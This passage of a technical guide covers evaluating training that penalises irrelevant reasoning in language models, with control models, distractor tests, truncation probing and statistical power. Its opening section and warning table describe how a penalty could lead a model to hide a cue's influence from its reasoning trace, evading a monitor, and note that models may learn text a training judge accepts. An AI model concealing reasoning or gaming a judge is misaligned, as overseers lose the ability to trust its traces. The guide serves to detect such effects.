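A brief search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no study of how penalizing irrelevant reasoning, rather than length, affects monitorability. The results for length penalties may not carry over. In the test with users' views, short traces remained monitorable because they still described the user. A judge model could easily mark those descriptions as irrelevant to a question about tax policy, for example, and a penalty would then remove the evidence the monitor relied on.

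The risk to monitoring probably depends on what the penalty targets. Removing a repeated sentence still leaves the first one for a monitor to read, but removing text after the answer can hide any doubts expressed about that answer. Penalising any mention of irrelevant material carries the greatest risk, because the model can avoid the penalty either by ignoring the material or by using it without mentioning it.

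A developer could use Lewis-Lim and colleagues' medical questions to test whether a relevance penalty makes a model less susceptible to misleading cues. The developer would train one model with the relevance penalty and another with a length penalty that produces equally short traces, then add the cues to the questions. If the relevance penalty works as intended, the cues should change fewer of the first model's answers than the second's. If they change just as many and the first model's traces mention them less often, the penalty has only hidden their influence.

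## Judging whether the training worked

A model trained against spurious paths has usually had more training than its starting model and writes less, and it may also reason about fewer irrelevant things. Comparing only these two models can't separate the effects of these differences, so anyone deciding whether to accept the trained model needs to compare it with other models too.

### Two control models

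Two controls are essential. Both should use the same starting model, questions and computing time as the candidate. One uses ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The other also adds a penalty based only on length, tuned until its average response is as long as the candidate's.

A control trained with the ordinary objective shows how much of the gain comes from extra training, which can be most of it. On Qwen3-14B, plain GRPO came within 0.2 points of SWAP's accuracy and produced about a third of SWAP's reduction in length. A control matched only on the number of steps gets less training time than methods such as CLORE, which take longer per step.

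The length-only control measures the effect of brevity. Its responses have to be as long as the candidate's because accuracy often changes with length. In one of SWAP's ablations, Li and colleagues used a fixed penalty for every step, which gave 42.7% accuracy at 2,930 tokens, compared with 46.5% at 4,367 for the full method. The fixed penalty may be a worse objective, or it may have been too strong. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by training controls with several length budgets, plotting accuracy against length, and comparing the candidate with the control at the same length.

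A candidate objective will look better than it is if the control is weak. Liu and colleagues, who developed DLER, combined their improved training recipe with several length penalties on a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing the penalty traded accuracy against length, but no penalty was better on both. A hard length budget did at least as well as the more complicated penalties. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the same simple reward to separate the effect of the optimisation method from that of the reward. A hard budget with a good training recipe is therefore a sensible default for the control.

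Published scores can't replace controls trained and tested in the same setup. The DLER and SWAP papers report different results on the 2024 AIME for the same starting model: 29.8% with 16,916 tokens in one and 26.7% with 12,571 in the other. The scores of their trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, 34.4% with 3,551 tokens for DLER and 34.0% with 4,915 for SWAP, are therefore not enough to show that DLER's hard budget works better.

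If the candidate's objective depends on step labels, the developer can add a third control by shuffling the labels among the steps and training again, as Zhou and colleagues did with their link scores. If the result is just as good, the labels did not improve the training.

### Five kinds of test question

The developer should then compare all three models on five kinds of question.

| Questions | Spurious paths fell | Only length fell |
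|---|---|---|
| Clean | A smaller share of steps is irrelevant than in the length-only control, and accuracy is no worse | The share of irrelevant steps matches the length-only control |
| Familiar distractors | Distractors lower accuracy less than in either control | Distractors lower accuracy as much as in the length-only control |
| New kinds of distractor | The advantage over both controls remains | There is no advantage over the length-only control |
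| Hard | Accuracy and pass@k match ordinary training, with a smaller share of irrelevant steps | Traces are shorter, but the share of irrelevant steps is unchanged |
| Another domain | Distractors lower accuracy less there too | Traces are shorter there, but distractors do as much harm |

The share of steps that are irrelevant matters more than the number of irrelevant steps. If a trace shrinks from 40 steps to 20 and its irrelevant steps fall from 8 to 4, the share is still 20%, and an ordinary length penalty could have produced the same result.

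The right measure of robustness to distractors is the drop in accuracy when they are added. Suppose the candidate scores 80% on clean questions and 74% with distractors, while the length-only control scores 80% and 66%. Accuracy drops 6 points for the candidate and 14 for the control, so the candidate is more robust for a reason other than length. Fewer mentions of the distractor in the trace are weaker evidence, because the distractor may still influence the answer without being mentioned. Monitorability tests can check for this hidden influence.

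New distractors should differ in kind from those used in training, not just in wording. After training on irrelevant documents, a developer could test planted tasks or questions that resemble a famous puzzle. If the model's advantage disappears, that suggests it learned to recognise the training distractors. The test should also include passages needed to answer the question, to catch a model that has learned to ignore everything added to the prompt.

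Shorter traces in a new domain are not evidence of better reasoning there. After SWAP training on mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model's coding responses were 45% shorter but slightly less accurate.

Counting irrelevant steps requires a judge, which must itself be tested. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) inserts true but inefficient steps into ordinary traces and checks whether an evaluator detects them. In a check of 30 irrelevant and 30 circular insertions, 29 of the irrelevant steps and all of the circular ones were valid, so a judge that looks only for errors would miss nearly all of them. The judge should also be a different model from any judge used in training, because the model being evaluated may have learned to write text that the training judge accepts.

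### Truncation probing

These tests compare whole responses. To find where in a trace the reasoning stops helping, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced Step-wise Truncation Probing in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They divide a finished trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens, cut it after each step, and make the model answer immediately, 16 times at each cut. They also test the model with no reasoning and with the full trace.

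Let L(k) be the number of tokens in the first k of n steps, and P(k) the share of correct answers at that point. If k* is the earliest point with the highest accuracy, then

excess length = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

lost accuracy = P(k*) − P(n)

The paper calls these the Overthinking Ratio and Accuracy Degradation. Here is an invented trace for the pencil question.

| Text kept | Tokens | Correct answers out of 16 | Accuracy |
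|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 25% |
| Sets up 7 boxes of 12 | 200 | 8 | 50% |
| Multiplies and gets 84 | 400 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Wonders whether boxes were smaller in 1987 | 700 | 10 | 62.5% |
| Returns to boxes of 12 | 1,000 | 12 | 75% |

Accuracy peaks at 400 tokens. Excess length is 1 − 400/1,000, or 60%, and lost accuracy is 87.5% − 75%, or 12.5 points.

Across six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, excess length averaged 64% and lost accuracy averaged 9 points. The two measures often diverged. On MATH-500, excess length was 79% but lost accuracy was only 1.8 points, while on graduate-level science questions, excess length was 61% and lost accuracy was 17 points. If training reduces excess length but not lost accuracy, it has probably removed mostly harmless text. A fall in lost accuracy relative to the length-only control is better evidence that the model has stopped abandoning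 correct answers it had already reached.

Excess length and lost accuracy are both biased upwards, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Reducing the number of answers per cut from 16 to 4 raised average excess length to 75% and lost accuracy to 11 points. The bias also grows with the number of cuts. If the true accuracy were 50% throughout a trace, the best of 20 cuts with 16 answers each would score about 73% on average, giving a lost accuracy of 23 points when nothing was lost. With five cuts, the false loss would be about 14 points. A model can therefore seem to have improved just by writing shorter traces. To remove this bias from the estimate of lost accuracy, evaluators can use half the answers to choose the best cut and the other half to measure accuracy there and at the end of the trace.

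Probing also misses irrelevant text that comes before the peak, so the judge's count of irrelevant steps is still necessary. If the trace had opened with the remark about 1987, it would have counted as part of the useful 400 tokens.

Based on the same measurements, stopping the original model early may be an alternative that takes less compute than training. Guan and colleagues calculated that choosing the best stopping point for every trace could match full-trace accuracy with only 14% of the token budget. That calculation uses the correct answers, and the practical methods they tested did worse. Still, a trained model that can't beat simple early stopping may not be worth the compute needed to train it.

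### How large a difference the test can detect

Many of the differences in this field are only a few points, and small tests cannot detect them. For N questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error of one pass is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

With 30 AIME questions and 50% accuracy, this is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. A 95% interval extends roughly 18 points either way.

Sampling more answers per question makes a benchmark score more precise, but only up to a limit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers removes only prediction noise. If a model solves ten of 30 questions with probability 0.9, ten with probability 0.5 and ten with probability 0.1, its score from one answer per question has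 a standard error of 9.1 points. Averaging 16 answers per question lowers it to 6.2, but even an unlimited number would leave it at 6.0. In Guan and colleagues' results, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.3% on 90 AIME questions with 16 responses to each, and the 95% interval still ran from 40.1% to 56.5%.

Results also vary widely between repeated runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in single-try accuracy, with the largest variation on small competition tests. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on the 2025 AIME can give quite different results.

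Comparing the models question by question, called pairing, lets the test detect smaller differences, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In Wang's example of 164 coding questions and models that score about 50%, the models must differ by 11 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with one answer per question and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging many answers per question lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

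Versions of the same question with different distractors are not independent, so a test with 100 questions and five distractors for each still has only 100 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem by resampling each question together with all its variants. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be a false alarm, and sets equivalence bounds in advance. A developer could decide beforehand, for example, to accept the candidate only if the confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 2 points. Failing to find a significant loss is not enough, because a very small test would almost never detect one.

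None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model several times with different random seeds, and accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe. The paper estimates that establishing a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 training runs per condition, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. Average trace length, however, stayed between 132 and 152 words across three seeds. If training against spurious paths behaves similarly, one run may be enough to show that traces became shorter, but not that accuracy improved by 2 points.

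### When an efficiency score hides lost accuracy

Some papers combine accuracy and length into one number. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple version that divides accuracy by the product of the number of parameters and the number of tokens. If a model goes from 80% accuracy with 4,000 tokens to 60% with 2,000, this score rises by half.

The Accuracy-Efficiency score that Wu and colleagues use for CLORE gives more weight to accuracy. If ΔL is the relative reduction in length and ΔA the relative change in accuracy, both measured against the untrained model, then

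AE = ΔL + 3ΔA if accuracy rises, and ΔL − 5|ΔA| if it falls

On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 73.0% with 2,600 tokens. The table applies the formula to two trained versions.

| | DAPO | DAPO with CLORE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| Tokens | 1,694 | 1,231 |
| ΔL | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 3ΔA | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| AE score | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Adding CLORE lowers accuracy by 2 points but raises the score. The printed scores differ but also rise, from 0.71 to 1.30. The heavier weight on accuracy losses doesn't apply here because both versions are more accurate than the untrained model. Even with DAPO as the baseline, CLORE would score +0.14, because the 27% reduction in tokens is larger than the 2.6% relative loss of accuracy multiplied by five.

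*EffiReason-Bench* (2025) criticises both scores and proposes one in which shorter responses cannot fully make up for lost accuracy. Even a better formula doesn't show whether accuracy or length changed, so a developer should first set a minimum accuracy and then compare lengths only among models that meet it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends separately reporting the share of responses that finish within the token limit, the accuracy of those responses, and their length. Suppose that before training, 70% of responses finish and 80% of those are correct, giving an overall accuracy of 56%. If 90% finish after training and 70% of those are correct, overall accuracy rises to 63% even though finished responses are less often correct. That drop may occur because the newly finished questions are harder, so the developer should repeat the test with a much higher limit.

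### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate beats its starting model but not ordinary reinforcement learning | Extra practice | Compare accuracy and length with the length-only control |
| Distractors do as much harm as in the length-only control | Training only shortened traces | Compare the share of irrelevant steps, using a judge that detects inserted ones |
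| The trace mentions distractors less, but they do as much harm | Hidden influence | Run monitorability tests with added cues |
| The advantage disappears with new distractors | The model learned the form of the training distractors | Retrain with more kinds and hold one kind back |
| Accuracy falls when an added passage is needed | The model ignores all added material | Change a fact in the passage and see whether the answer changes |
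| Single-try accuracy rises while pass@k or entropy falls | Lost exploration | Compare pass@k on hard questions with ordinary training |
| Excess length falls but lost accuracy does not | Training removed mostly harmless text | Delete matched relevant and irrelevant steps and let the model continue |
| The gain shrinks with a higher token limit | More responses were finishing in time | Compare accuracy at a limit that almost all responses meet |
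| The efficiency score rises while accuracy falls | Token savings outweigh errors in the formula | Run a paired accuracy test with a limit on losses set in advance |
| The gain comes from one training run or 30 questions | Chance | Add questions, then repeat the training with new seeds |
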